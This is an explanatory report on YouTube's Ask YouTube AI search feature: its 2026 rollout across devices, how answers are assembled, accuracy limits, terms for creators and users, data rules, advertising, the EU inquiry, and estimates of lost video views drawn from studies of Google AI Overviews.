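One early user, who was afraid of heights, asked about section 400 of the Sphere in Las Vegas. A clip filmed from a seat there shows the drop in front, the rows below and how much of the floor is visible, so the viewer can decide whether the seat is bearable without relying on someone else's description of it as steep.

This works only if the camera was in section 400. A clip from a lower section would look just as convincing and could reassure someone who then finds the real seat unbearable. The person asking has never been there, so they are unlikely to spot the mistake. If the person filming never says the section number, the transcript won't identify the section, and the software must rely on the title, a chapter heading or a sign in the picture.

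Clips are less useful for the road trip. Footage of Big Sur may help someone decide whether to stop there, but much of the plan consists of driving times and prices, so the written part of the answer has to do more than introduce the videos.

### Writing the text

According to Albergotti, the AI "writes only the connective tissue", which suggests short passages that introduce one clip and lead to the next. This is accurate for the footage, which comes from existing videos and which YouTube has ruled out merging into an AI-made video, but it understates what the model does with text.

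Android Authority described an Apollo 11 summary from the April test that let readers learn facts without playing a video. Search Engine Journal's reporter received a table that put data from several videos side by side, which none of the creators had done. Social Media Today quoted YouTube as promising an itinerary for the road trip "instead of a list of videos".

If one creator spent the first night in Monterey and another drove straight on to Big Sur, a model writing an itinerary from their videos has to choose between the two trips, or combine parts of both and check that the distances still work. The resulting plan is the model's work, even if every stop in it came from a video.

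YouTube's own help page also fits poorly with the narrow description. There, YouTube refers to "text answers" that draw on live information from the web as well as on YouTube, and says that users can ask for a particular tone or style. A model that only introduced clips would have little use for the web. YouTube could have cut the text back between the tests in April and Albergotti's article in late July, but this is unlikely, because in September the company was adding shopping features that may arrange product reviews into a comparison table, as Southern (2026) reported in *YouTube Adds Shopping Features To Ask YouTube AI Search*.

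Live web information can supply details that have changed since a video was made, such as a road closure after last week's landslide or a campsite's higher prices. But if the system picks an outdated or unreliable page, the model may accurately repeat a false statement. Mixing web and video sources also makes answers harder to check. A sentence about a road closure might appear beside a clip of the same road that contains nothing about the closure. YouTube's help page does not explain how to tell which statements came from the web and which from a video.

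YouTube says the extra sources also make Ask YouTube load more slowly than an ordinary search, which only has to return a ranked list. Ask YouTube has to analyse several types of content, including live web information, and then write a full answer. YouTube says it is working on the speed but has given no loading times.

A summary can be wrong even when every source is right. Suppose a creator says that a stretch of coast takes three hours to drive without stopping. If the model leaves out "without stopping", the second day of the itinerary no longer works, even though the time is correct and the link leads to the right moment in the video. The false claim about the Steam Controller in the April test may have been this kind of error.

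The research systems show why this stage remains difficult. In *MARQUIS*, the model that writes the article never sees the videos and works from other models' notes. This saves computing power, but mistakes in the notes can pass into the article. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore had a separate model estimate how well each video supported the notes taken from it, so that the system could discard poorly supported notes. They also tested the system with exactly the right videos supplied, so search errors could not have lowered its scores. Human judges gave the basic method an average of 3.09 out of 5. The best method, which used the videos to answer a series of specific questions before writing the article, scored 3.83.

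*Catching Hallucinated Citations* describes another safeguard, in which the model must attach a video timestamp to every claim and the system then verifies the draft. YouTube has not said whether Ask YouTube uses either safeguard.

A system can perform well at every step and still produce a noticeable number of flawed pages, because small error rates add up. If splitting the question, choosing a video, finding the moment, picking sources and writing the summary each went right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, all five would go right only 59% of the time. The 90% is hypothetical, and an answer can still be good despite some mistakes, such as one weak video among six.

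### What Google has not disclosed

Google has not named the model behind Ask YouTube, but it is almost certainly a version of Gemini. YouTube says that the separate watch-page tool runs on Gemini models, and at I/O Pichai introduced Ask YouTube straight after talking about conversations with Gemini inside Google's products. The version is much less certain. Google's *9 demos of Gemini Omni and Gemini 3.5 in action* named Gemini 3.5 Flash as the default for AI Mode in May, but YouTube may use a different version. Ask YouTube may also use several models, perhaps a small, fast one to split the question and a stronger one to write the answer. Without a version number, outsiders cannot tell whether YouTube has since replaced the model that produced an error they found in April.

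YouTube also does not disclose how much weight it gives to relevance, engagement and quality, as is the case for ordinary search. In April, Search Engine Journal noted that YouTube had not explained why one video becomes the main citation while another becomes a supporting one or does not appear. By 2 September, the site had found only the three general criteria on YouTube's help pages. A creator whose Big Sur video ends up at the bottom of the page therefore cannot know whether the title was unclear, viewers left too early or the system rated another channel as more trustworthy.

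It is also unclear whether Ask YouTube personalises its answers, as ordinary YouTube search can. Pichai promised "videos that best match your interest", which could refer to a viewer's tastes or to the subject of the question. The failed requests for previously watched videos show that Ask YouTube could not look through a person's history on request, but the history could still influence which videos it ranks first.

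## The July 2026 opening and its terms for creators and users

On 6 July 2026, YouTube opened Ask YouTube to people who had not volunteered for a test. A Google employee named Dave announced the change in a pinned post on YouTube's community forum and answered questions the company expected from viewers and creators. The post, which PPC Land covered in detail, is the main public statement of the feature's terms.

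### Who could use it

Signed-in users in the United States aged 13 or over could now use Ask YouTube when searching in English on a desktop computer. The April test was limited to Premium members aged 18 or over, according to Search Engine Land's *Ask YouTube AI search experience expands to U.S. desktop users*. Americans must be at least 13 to manage an ordinary Google account, so nearly everyone who had one met the new age limit.

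YouTube still excluded supervised accounts, which parents manage for their children, and anyone who wasn't signed in. It gave no reason for requiring an account. Signing in lets YouTube apply the age limit and links each conversation to an account, where the user can find and delete it. YouTube promised phone access, more languages and more countries "in the coming months".

YouTube also said that Ask YouTube would not replace its existing search. Dave wrote that "standard Search is here to stay." Users could return to the ordinary results by clicking "All" in an Ask YouTube answer or by going back to the home page. Social Media Today also described the feature as an optional add-on. However, YouTube did not promise to leave the ordinary results page unchanged, and in October it began testing short AI answers at the top of that page.

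The post had 182 replies when PPC Land captured it. Most of the visible comments came from people with account problems, such as removed videos or channels, and had nothing to do with search. One commenter called the feature "a good move with AI". Another called it "useless" and asked for a setting to hide the button, which they said was "cluttering" the search bar.

PPC Land found no answer to that request, and YouTube listed no such setting on its help page in late July. Before the July opening, people who disliked the button could stay out of the test. The button is still less intrusive than Google's AI Overviews, because people get an answer from it only if they click.

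### Views and money

YouTube told creators that views of "Shorts, videos, and previews within Ask YouTube responses" would count "just like normal views". These views add to a video's total and count towards eligibility for the YouTube Partner Program, through which creators share in YouTube's revenue. About 3 million channels belong to the program. According to Albergotti, YouTube has paid creators more than $100 billion over the past four years.

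The company also promised that videos in answers would show their titles and channel names. It described Ask YouTube as an extra way for viewers to discover a channel and said it "drives highly engaged users to your content", but published no figures to support this.

A view is not a payment, and YouTube's promise was about views. The table shows how far the July terms went.

| What the user does | Does it count as a view? | Does the creator earn advertising money? |
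|---|---|---|
| Opens the full video from an answer | Yes | Presumably, as after an ordinary search |
| Plays a Short inside the answer | Yes | YouTube did not say |
| Plays a short preview of a longer video | Yes | YouTube did not say |
| Reads the text and plays nothing | There is no view to count | YouTube announced no payment |

A channel in the Partner Program earns advertising income from the ads YouTube shows with its videos, so a preview that plays without an ad can add to the view count without bringing in advertising money. Albergotti reports that Ask YouTube views "count toward monetization", which could mean they earn money directly or only help a channel qualify. The issue hardly arose in April because the testers were Premium members, who see videos without ads.

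YouTube has promised to count previews as views. Videos in an answer play when the user hovers over them, so a creator may gain a view from someone who never opens the video. YouTube has not said how long a preview must run before it counts.

These extra views could also make a creator's statistics harder to read. Suppose a 20-minute video on fixing a garage door gets 1,000 ordinary views averaging eight minutes each, for a total of 8,000 minutes. If it also gets 1,000 previews of 15 seconds each, its views double, but its total watch time rises by only 250 minutes, or about 3%. The average view falls from eight minutes to just over four. A creator who saw only the combined figures might wrongly conclude that the video had become more popular and less interesting.

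Previews in Ask YouTube may do little to help a new long-form channel qualify for payment unless viewers continue to the full video. One route into the program requires 4,000 hours of watch time on long-form videos. Shorts have a separate route based on views, and in October 2025 YouTube specified that time spent watching Shorts does not count towards the 4,000 hours. Even if 20-second previews counted in full, a channel would need 720,000 preview views to reach that total. A viewer who watched ten minutes of the full video would contribute the same watch time as 30 previews.

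As with the AI clip carousel, creators get no view when people only read the text of an answer drawn from their videos. PPC Land pointed out that YouTube's announcement did not address whether the feature would keep people from clicking on videos, and that this would have to be measured separately once usage data became available.

Creators could measure some of it themselves if YouTube told them how often a video appeared in answers, how often people played the preview and how many then opened the video. YouTube did not say in July whether its analytics would separate this traffic from other views. PPC Land inferred that Ask YouTube traffic would count toward the same totals without being reported separately.

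YouTube also offered creators no way to keep a public video out of the answers, either in the July post or on its help page. A creator could presumably make a video private, but that would also remove it from ordinary search, which few creators who depend on being found would accept.

In October, YouTube announced AI answers in ordinary search results, again without mentioning how it would compensate creators for them (Siddiqui, 2026, *YouTube's new search feature takes a page from Google Search*). This omission matters more than the one in July because these answers can appear without anyone asking for them.

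### Advice on getting into the answers

YouTube recommended only descriptive titles, clear chapters and "unique, high-quality content" to creators who wanted to appear in Ask YouTube. It has long given creators similar advice about ordinary search.

Chapters probably matter more in Ask YouTube than in ordinary search, because the system is looking for a passage as well as a video. If a video were called "I finally fixed it!" and its chapters "Part 1", "Part 2" and "Part 3", those titles wouldn't help the system answer a question about a garage door that reverses before it closes. If the creator renamed the video "Garage door won't close: three fixes" and one chapter "Realigning the safety sensors", the system could use the titles to identify the subject and find where the relevant passage starts.

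This advice can conflict with other ways of attracting viewers. A vague title such as "I finally fixed it!" may draw clicks by withholding the subject that a descriptive title would reveal. A precise chapter can also make it easier for a viewer to watch 40 seconds and leave, so the creator appears in the answer but may lose watch time. YouTube has not published a comparison of channels that did and didn't follow its advice, so creators can't tell whether the gain from appearing in answers outweighs the possible loss of clicks and watch time.

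By the end of July, there was already a "cottage industry" of guides to "Ask YouTube SEO", according to Albergotti. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the practice of adjusting material so that it ranks higher. The feature had been open to the public for less than four weeks, and the guides were based on little information about the ranking. They could reasonably repeat the advice about titles and chapters, but there was no official basis for promising a particular position.

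YouTube applies the same rules to AI-generated videos as to others. Software can write chapters and descriptive titles in seconds, so they do little to separate careful work from mass-produced work. Other signals, such as engagement, may do more. If people quickly abandon a poor AI-generated repair video, that should count against it.

That safeguard works less well for a new video with few viewers or for a false detail that viewers don't notice. YouTube has not published what share of the videos in its answers are AI-generated, so how common the problem is remains unknown.

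### What happens to users' questions

A typed question can reveal more about a user than a few keywords would. The early user who asked what section 400 of the Sphere was like also mentioned a fear of heights, which a search for "Sphere section 400" would not have shown. Gong told Albergotti that people were "clearly sharing the full extent of their underlying intent." This helps the system find a suitable video and also gives Google more information about the person asking.

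YouTube set out its data rules on the feature's help page. In late July, they were as follows:

- YouTube collects the questions people ask, the feedback they give on answers and other data about how they use the tool.
- It may use this information to improve its products, services and machine-learning technologies.
- Human reviewers may read conversations and write notes on them.
- YouTube keeps reviewed conversations separately for up to three years.
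- Users can look through and delete past conversations in My Activity, the page where Google lists what a person has done on its services.

Before reviewers see a conversation, YouTube disconnects it from the user's Google account and runs automated tools to remove personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers. Software can find these fairly easily because they have a recognisable format, but it may miss a sentence about a child's illness, a small town and an unusual job, which could identify a family to someone who knew them. YouTube tells users not to enter confidential information or anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

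YouTube does not explain on the page whether deleting a conversation in My Activity also removes a copy that a reviewer has read. That copy may well remain, because the company has already disconnected it from the account and stored it elsewhere. Users who want to keep a detail private would do better not to include it in their questions.

YouTube automatically deletes conversations with the watch-page tool from a user's account after 45 days. The help page for Ask YouTube gives no automatic deletion period, which leaves users to delete those conversations themselves. YouTube has not explained the difference. One possible reason is that people may want to return to a travel plan months later, whereas a question about a particular video soon stops being useful.

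The July opening also extended these rules to 13- to 17-year-olds. The company's page lists no separate data rules for them.

Some of the page was out of date. Three weeks after the desktop opening, YouTube still described Ask YouTube as an experiment for Premium members who had opted in and a limited number of other US users. The data rules were also written for an experiment. When answering whether it used conversations to show people ads, YouTube wrote, "No, in this experimental phase your conversations aren't being used to show you ads."

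The promise applies only during the experimental phase, for which YouTube gave no end date. The wider release that Hutchinson reported in October makes "experimental" a less fitting description. YouTube could start using conversations for advertising without breaking the July promise if it first declared the experiment over. There is no evidence that it has done so.

### Advertising and YouTube's revenue

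The promise about conversations applies to how YouTube chooses ads for a particular person. YouTube could still put ads in the answers based on the topic alone, such as a hotel ad beside a road-trip plan. Albergotti reported in late July that YouTube had left ads "untouched". Moxley declined to tell him whether Google might add the feature to its main search engine or to the Gemini app.

Google already has a plan for advertising in AI answers elsewhere. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce business, said of AI Mode that "the best ads must be answers," according to PPC Land. YouTube has not announced any plan to sell advertising in Ask YouTube's product-comparison tables, which Southern reported in September, though they would be an obvious place for it.

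YouTube has a large advertising business to protect. It took in $11.1 billion from ads in the second quarter of 2026, and Pichai (2026) put the growth from a year earlier at 13% in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. In the third quarter, it took in $11.2 billion, up 9%, Cobb (2026) reported in *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. If growth had stayed at 13%, third-quarter ad revenue would have been roughly $400 million higher.

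Ask YouTube opened to desktop users six days into that quarter, but nothing published ties the slower growth to the feature. A large effect is unlikely because, from July to September, Ask YouTube was open only to people in the United States, mostly on computers, and they had to click a button to use it. The phone version came after the quarter ended.

Growth in Google's search advertising slowed at the same time. Revenue from Google Search and related services grew by 17% in the second quarter, according to Pichai, and by about 12% in the third, according to Cobb. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), citing a regulatory filing by Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported that clicks on these ads rose by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months. The average price of a click rose by 4% in both periods.

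The slowdown in both businesses suggests a cause other than Ask YouTube. It could have been weaker demand from advertisers, or a comparison with a strong quarter the year before. AI answers in Google Search may also have slowed the Search business, but Pichai told investors in July that AI Mode was increasing the total number of searches. The quarterly totals don't show which of these explanations are correct.

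They would be more informative alongside usage figures for Ask YouTube. On the July call, Pichai said how many people had used the watch-page tool in June and called early engagement encouraging. He gave no number for the search feature, saying only that Google was bringing it to YouTube. Without that number, outsiders can't work out how many ordinary searches it has replaced, or how much advertising was lost with them.

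### The European inquiry into YouTube videos and AI

On 9 December 2025, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a formal investigation into Google's use of online content for AI. The inquiry covers web publishers' material and videos uploaded to YouTube (Fortune, 2025). The Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* said officials would examine whether Google had imposed unfair terms on publishers and creators, and whether it had given itself privileged access to their content, which could put rival AI developers at a disadvantage.

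Anyone who uploads a video to YouTube must give Google permission to use it for several purposes, including training generative AI models. Google does not pay creators for this use, according to PPC Land. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google's use of content for AI* explained that the Commission is concerned that creators receive no "appropriate compensation" and cannot refuse. Although creators gave permission, the Commission is asking whether Google made them accept unfair terms in order to use YouTube.

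Training on a video adjusts a model's internal numbers, and the model may later use what it learned without citing a source. When it answers a question, Ask YouTube instead finds an existing video, plays part of it and shows who made it. A creator might object to training but welcome appearing in answers, or accept both if paid for them. The inquiry therefore does not directly test the July terms on views and previews.

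The part of the Commission's inquiry that deals with websites is more relevant to Ask YouTube. It covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, which publishers say reduce their readership. A creator whose video supplied a line in an Ask YouTube itinerary could make a similar complaint.

In June 2026, Google let web publishers opt out of its AI search features without affecting their ordinary search ranking, an option YouTube has not offered creators. The United Kingdom ordered Google to provide such a choice the same day. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the dilemma for publishers. Those that stay in may lose readers to the summaries, while those that opt out give up space in the part of the page that people increasingly see first.

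In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August, asking whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would persuade them to. A similar opt-out on YouTube would give creators a similar choice. A comedian might lose little by leaving Ask YouTube, while someone who makes repair videos could lose the people most likely to need those videos.

On 31 October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that five French publishers' associations had submitted new evidence to the Commission's investigation, gathered after AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July. Fines could reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. The Commission has said that opening an investigation does not prejudge its outcome.

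Any decision would apply in the European Union, where Ask YouTube is not yet available. It could still affect American creators if Google changed its terms everywhere, as it did with the opt-out for websites after the British order.

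## Phones, televisions and ordinary search results, August to October 2026

YouTube opened Ask YouTube to US desktop users in July 2026, then brought it to phones and more televisions. In mid-October, the company began a small test that puts Ask YouTube answers at the top of ordinary search results. The test revived the argument over whether AI answers will reduce creators' views.

### Televisions first, then phones

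Ask YouTube reached televisions before phones. On 30 May, Tech-ish (2026) described a test of the search on smart TVs and streaming sticks with a small group of users. They were Premium subscribers in the United States, according to Android Authority's *YouTube for TVs is getting another dose of Gemini* (2026). Viewers could press the remote's microphone button on the home or search page and say, for example, "Find one-hour relaxing cooking videos." They could also type a few keywords and select the Ask YouTube button.

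Voice input is more useful on a television than on a computer. Ask YouTube works best with long requests, and typing one with a remote usually means selecting one letter at a time.

Pressing the microphone button while a video was playing opened the separate watch-page tool, which YouTube had brought to televisions in March. The same button opened either tool, depending on what was on the screen, which may help explain why news reports so often treat them as one.

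On 12 August, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube expands access to its in-app AI chatbot* that all signed-in US viewers aged 13 or over could now use the search on computers, phones and televisions. McNeal reported the same news a day later and said phone users would find an "Ask" button in the search bar.

On 12 October, YouTube announced the phone version again. McNeal wrote that Ask YouTube had been available on the web and on TV and was now "expanding to a new platform", but he had already listed mobile devices as a place to use it in his August article.

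YouTube made the first announcement in a community forum thread, where it also announced the October search test. McNeal described the first announcement as the expansion of an experiment. YouTube made the second on its official blog. Most likely, YouTube began turning the feature on for phones in August and declared it a regular part of the app in October. It is unknown how many phones had the button in between, so an American who couldn't find it in September may not have received it yet.

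Reports also disagree about when people stopped needing a Premium subscription. Romero (2026), in *YouTube's contextual AI search rolls out to all users*, wrote on 13 October that Ask YouTube was "no longer a YouTube Premium feature" and that all users could now have it. On computers, however, YouTube had dropped the requirement three months earlier. In a 6 July post, it opened the desktop version to signed-in viewers without a subscription, as Search Engine Land reported at the time. YouTube did not require a subscription in its August announcement either.

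YouTube added to the confusion by keeping the old Premium wording on its help page into late July. Hutchinson's August article wrongly said the April test ran on phones rather than desktop computers. In October, Hutchinson wrongly traced Ask YouTube back to 2023, the year YouTube began testing the watch-page tool.

The announcements and reports fit together as follows.

| Device | First known access | Access without Premium | How to start |
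|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 27 April, for Premium members who opted in | 6 July | Click "Ask YouTube" in the search bar |
| Television | Around 30 May, for a few Premium members | Announced by 12 August, and again in October | Speak into the remote, or type a search and select "Ask YouTube" |
| Phone | Announced by 12 August | From the first announcement | Tap the search icon, then "Ask" |

### Who can use it now

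On all three kinds of device, the search is still available only to signed-in US users aged 13 or over. It is not available on supervised children's accounts or in the YouTube Kids app, so the phrase "all US users" in headlines was too broad. McNeal reported that YouTube has not ruled out bringing the search to YouTube Kids later.

English is the only language YouTube has named for the search. The company kept its July promise of more devices within about three months. In August, it repeated its promise of more countries and languages, again without giving dates.

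### AI answers above the list of videos

On 16 October, Siddiqui reported that YouTube had begun testing what he called Ask YouTube search previews. Some signed-in desktop users in the United States who search in English may now see an AI-written answer above the usual list of videos, without having to open Ask YouTube first. The answer combines written advice with "key moments", which are links to particular times in relevant videos.

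YouTube said that AI answers may appear for open-ended, how-to or skill-based questions "without a single right answer", when an overview can add context to a list of videos. Its example is "how do I get marks off painted walls?" Users can click "Show more" to read the full response and ask follow-up questions, or scroll down to the ordinary results.

YouTube said only that people in the experiment "may see" an AI response, and it limited the test to certain kinds of question. A search for a song title or a favourite comedian would presumably still return only videos. Hutchinson (2026) quoted YouTube's statement in *YouTube tests AI replies in searches*, but described the test as AI replies for every search.

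YouTube included no pictures of the new layout in its announcement, so the size of the preview is unknown. A three-line preview would leave the first video visible beneath it, but one that fills the screen would make people scroll past the answer every time they want the old list. YouTube has not said when the test will end or whether a wider release will follow.

### An answer nobody asked for

With the Ask YouTube button, people choose an AI answer before they search. Someone who wants to watch a favourite decorator repaint a hallway can ignore the button and get the same results as before. In the new test, people type an ordinary search, and YouTube's software then determines whether an AI answer would be useful.

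Previews in ordinary search results could put AI answers on many more searches, because a default setting usually reaches far more people than an option they have to find and choose. YouTube has published no usage figures for Ask YouTube, but suppose, as an invented example, that people click the button in one of every 50 searches for household advice. If YouTube showed a preview on half of all such searches, AI answers would appear 25 times as often, even if nobody changed their habits.

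People who press the button probably have complicated questions, such as how to plan a trip, that an ordinary search might have answered badly. The preview also shows answers to people who would have been content to pick a video from the list. Creators have more to lose from this second group, because these people were already likely to watch something.

The page still shows the ordinary list of results, as YouTube promised in July, but the preview appears above it. Google's AI Overviews work in much the same way on the web, and critics base their case on that similarity.

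### The case that creators will lose views

Siddiqui argues that AI Overviews have decimated traffic to websites and practically killed the how-to article for many of them. He thinks the same could happen to how-to videos if the YouTube test succeeds. Viewers would benefit because they would no longer need to search through a 15-minute tutorial for the part they want, but he writes that the answers "practically steal" creators' views.

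For example, a creator might buy materials, test six ways to clean a painted wall on camera and find that a damp sponge with a little baking soda works best. The preview might summarize that result in one sentence, which a reader with a marked wall could follow without needing to watch the video.

How-to creators are especially at risk because YouTube has aimed the previews at their subjects. People often look up a repair just to get it done, and they leave once they know how. Comedians and musicians have much less to fear from a summary, because a written account of a joke or a song is a poor substitute for it.

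Viewers could also lose out in the long term, because the AI text depends on people continuing to test cleaning methods and film the results. If the summaries reduce creators' income enough, fewer people will make new tutorials, and the answers will rely increasingly on old ones. Each summary would still save its reader time, so YouTube's users might stay satisfied for years before the shortage of new tutorials became noticeable.

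The critics' case is weakest in its step from websites to videos. Siddiqui bases his prediction on a similar product and gives no figures for YouTube. He wrote within days of the test's announcement, when there had been little time to collect any.

### The case that creators will gain them

YouTube's case rests on its July claim, quoted by PPC Land, that Ask YouTube sends creators "highly engaged users". Someone who types a detailed question and then opens a video at the relevant point may be a better viewer than someone who clicks on a thumbnail out of curiosity. The answer can also include a small channel's video that ranks too low in ordinary search results for viewers to notice.

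YouTube also competes with text answers elsewhere, which was Moxley's argument for making search faster. The person with the marked wall can ask Google or a chatbot instead, and may then see no videos at all. On this view, the preview shouldn't be judged as if everyone would otherwise watch the tutorial, because some of those viewers would have left anyway and the preview at least shows them a video first.

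YouTube's business gives this argument some weight. The owner of an independent website bears most of the loss when a reader doesn't click through, but YouTube itself loses a chance to show an advertisement when a viewer doesn't open a video. TechRadar's *YouTube digs deeper into AI* quotes a YouTube executive as saying, "we only succeed when creators succeed".

But YouTube's interests match those of creators as a group much better than those of any one creator. If the person with the marked wall reads the answer in 20 seconds and then watches comedy for ten minutes, YouTube keeps the viewer and can still show ads, but the decorator loses a view to the comedian. So YouTube could be right that the feature increases viewing overall, and Siddiqui could also be right about how-to videos.

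The claim about "highly engaged users" also does not show that Ask YouTube made them more engaged. People who type long questions into it may have been more interested in the subject to begin with, and might have watched just as much after an ordinary search. To test this, YouTube would have to compare similar people with and without the feature, and it has published no such comparison.

### What happened to clicks on Google

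The best-known study of how people respond to AI Overviews is the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). Pew analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. In March 2025, they made 68,879 Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary.

People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

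The study had the advantage of recording what people did instead of asking them to remember it. But Google decided which searches got a summary, and summaries appeared more often on long searches and questions. A question such as "how many ounces are in a pint" may lead to few clicks with or without AI, so some of the gap between 8% and 15% could come from the kinds of searches that got summaries. Google rejected the findings, calling the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative.

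Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, produced a larger estimate. According to PPC Land, Ahrefs found that for top-ranking pages, AI Overviews were associated with a 58% lower click-through rate (the share of people shown a result who click on it).

Ahrefs compared 150,000 search terms that triggered AI Overviews with 150,000 informational ones that did not. It looked at the click-through rate of the top result for each group in December 2023, before AI Overviews were widespread, and again in December 2025. The change in the second group gave an estimate of what would have happened to the first group without AI Overviews. If the rate for ordinary informational searches had fallen from 8% to 4%, for example, Ahrefs would have expected the other group's rate to halve as well, and would have attributed only a further fall to the summaries. (These rates are illustrative.)

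This is better than a simple before-and-after comparison because it allows for other changes that affected both groups, but it still shows only a correlation. If the searches Google chose for AI Overviews were already losing clicks faster for another reason, such as people taking those questions to chatbots, the estimated effect of the summaries would include that loss too. Ahrefs also sells tools to people who worry about their search traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

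Pew counted clicks on any ordinary result, while Ahrefs looked only at the top one. The top result could lose more clicks than the results as a whole if a summary leads some readers to sites further down. Still, both found far fewer clicks when a summary appeared, and only a strong bias could explain the whole difference.

### How many more searches would make up the loss

YouTube can accept fewer clicks per search if people search more often. Before the change, *N* searches averaging *c* clicks each produce *Nc* clicks. If clicks per search fall by a fraction *d*, to *c*(1 − *d*), the number of searches must rise to *N*/(1 − *d*) to keep the same total, a proportional increase of *d*/(1 − *d*).

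With the Ahrefs figure, *d* is 0.58, and 0.58/0.42 is about 1.38. Searches would have to rise by about 138%, for example from 100 to 238, to keep clicks level.

| Fall in clicks per search | Extra searches needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 47%, the gap between Pew's two groups | 88% |
| 58%, the Ahrefs estimate | 138% |

To make up for a fall in clicks per search, the number of searches has to rise by a larger percentage, because the extra searches also produce fewer clicks. A small fall is fairly easy to make up, but if clicks per search fall by more than 50%, searches have to more than double.

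Across a whole site, a smaller increase in searches would offset the lost clicks, because AI answers appear on only some searches. Suppose a search preview appeared on one in ten YouTube searches and cut clicks on those searches by 58%. If those searches had previously produced as many clicks on average as others, total clicks would fall by 5.8%, and about 6% more searches of the usual mix would make up for it. An AI feature that people like could plausibly increase searches by that much.

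If nearly all the searches that lead to a channel with only cleaning videos trigger a preview, its creator needs close to the full 138%, and the new searches have to be about cleaning. Extra searches for travel advice would restore YouTube's total but wouldn't help this creator.

Pichai may well be right that AI Mode increases the number of Google searches, but websites still lose clicks overall unless that increase offsets the fall in clicks per search. The same would apply if YouTube announced that Ask YouTube had led people to search more.

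### Why the web figures may not apply to YouTube

The biggest difference is that a clip played inside an Ask YouTube answer counts as a view, while a website gets nothing from a person who reads an AI Overview and doesn't click. The company calls the new previews "Ask YouTube responses", so the July rule probably covers clips played in them too, though the company hasn't said so specifically.

This means views could rise even if far fewer people opened videos. For example, if 100 searches used to lead to 60 full videos, each watched for six minutes on average, a 58% fall would reduce that to about 25 videos. If people also played 40 clips of 15 seconds each, total views would rise from 60 to 65, but total watch time would fall from 360 minutes to 160.

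YouTube could then claim to be right by citing an 8% increase in views, and creators could do the same by citing a 56% fall in watch time. The fall in watch time would be the more accurate measure for a creator who earns money from advertisements on full videos. A click-through rate from the web cannot show which of these outcomes is more likely, because a web page has no equivalent of the 15-second clip.

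If clips in the previews start playing when the mouse passes over them, as they do in full answers, the count would also include views from people trying to get past the answer to the ordinary results.

People also go to YouTube expecting to watch something. They can learn from a sentence to use baking soda, but they need a video to see how hard to rub and what the paint looks like when it begins to wear away. Many repairs, dance steps and sewing techniques also need to be demonstrated. The loss would therefore be smaller on YouTube than on the web, at least for skills that are difficult to describe.

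Another difference suggests a bigger loss. Google's results pages had shown short answers, maps and sports scores for years before AI Overviews, so many people had already stopped clicking through to websites for simple facts. YouTube's list contained only videos, so anyone who wanted the information had to open one. Text answers could therefore take away video views from people looking for simple facts, a kind of traffic that websites had already lost to Google's older features.

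Search is also only one source of views. YouTube recommends videos on its home page and beside whatever a person is watching, and the preview doesn't affect those recommendations directly. A channel that people find mostly through recommendations would lose few views even if its search traffic halved. Tutorials tend to depend more on search, because most people look for help with a problem, such as a wall stain, only once they have it.

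The Google studies give good reason to expect that fewer people will open videos from searches with a preview, but they are a poor basis for estimating the size of the drop. The risk is greatest for short, practical tutorials whose main result fits in a sentence, and probably small for videos that people watch for the person or the performance.

### How the effect could be measured

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how Ask YouTube has affected views, watch time or the number of searches. YouTube has not released the usage data that outsiders would need to do this.

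The October test gives YouTube a good opportunity to find out whether the previews change how people behave. YouTube controls who sees the previews, so it could show them to a randomly chosen group of eligible users and withhold them from another. With enough people in each group, any lasting difference in behaviour would come from the previews and not from the kinds of question people asked. This would avoid the main weakness of both the Pew and Ahrefs studies.

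The comparison would have to cover all of each person's activity over several weeks. YouTube expects that a person with previews might open fewer videos from each search but return to the site more often, and clicks per search would miss that benefit. YouTube would also need to count clips separately from full videos and report results for how-to channels on their own, because a site-wide average could hold steady even if repair tutorials lost half their audience and comedy gained it.

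Outsiders can do much less. A creator can watch for a fall in traffic from particular searches, but cannot tell which searchers saw a preview. Because the test group is small, even a large effect on those people might go unnoticed in a channel's totals. If one searcher in 100 saw previews and opened 58% fewer videos as a result, the channel's search traffic would fall by about 0.6%, well within normal week-to-week variation.

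## Questions about a single video or live stream, September to November 2026

Viewers use Ask YouTube on the watch page after opening a video, so the creator usually already has the view, whereas a search preview can answer a question before anyone opens a video. YouTube first tested the watch-page tool in 2023. In September 2026, Google announced a new way for it to examine videos, and in November YouTube extended it to some live streams.

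### How the watch-page tool differs from the search

Someone watching a 40-minute video about baking bread might ask how long the second rise took. The watch-page tool answers from that video, so it can't choose the wrong one, as Ask YouTube search can, but it can still misinterpret the video.

YouTube says the tool, like the search, also draws on the web. An answer about the second rise could therefore combine the baker's own timing with a general rule from a website.

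The watch-page tool is also available to far more people than the search, which works only in the United States. In August 2026, YouTube listed 44 languages for the tool, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and about 190 countries and territories. The list includes India and Brazil but not Australia or any of the 27 members of the European Union, even though the tool can answer in German, French and Polish. YouTube gives no reason for these gaps.

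Even in the listed countries, the button appears only on selected videos. It works on phones, computers, smart TVs and game consoles, but viewers whose TV doesn't support voice input have to choose from suggested questions.

Pichai said more than 140 million people "engaged" with the tool in June 2026, Search Engine Journal reported. That is about seven times the 20 million YouTube gave for December 2025. YouTube added the television version between those dates, which may account for some of the growth. "Engaged" could include people who tapped one suggested question and never used the tool again.

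YouTube's promise not to use conversations to show people ads is also firmer for the watch-page tool than for the search, where it covers only the experimental phase. YouTube says it will tell users clearly if the watch-page policy changes.

### Sampling at a fixed rate

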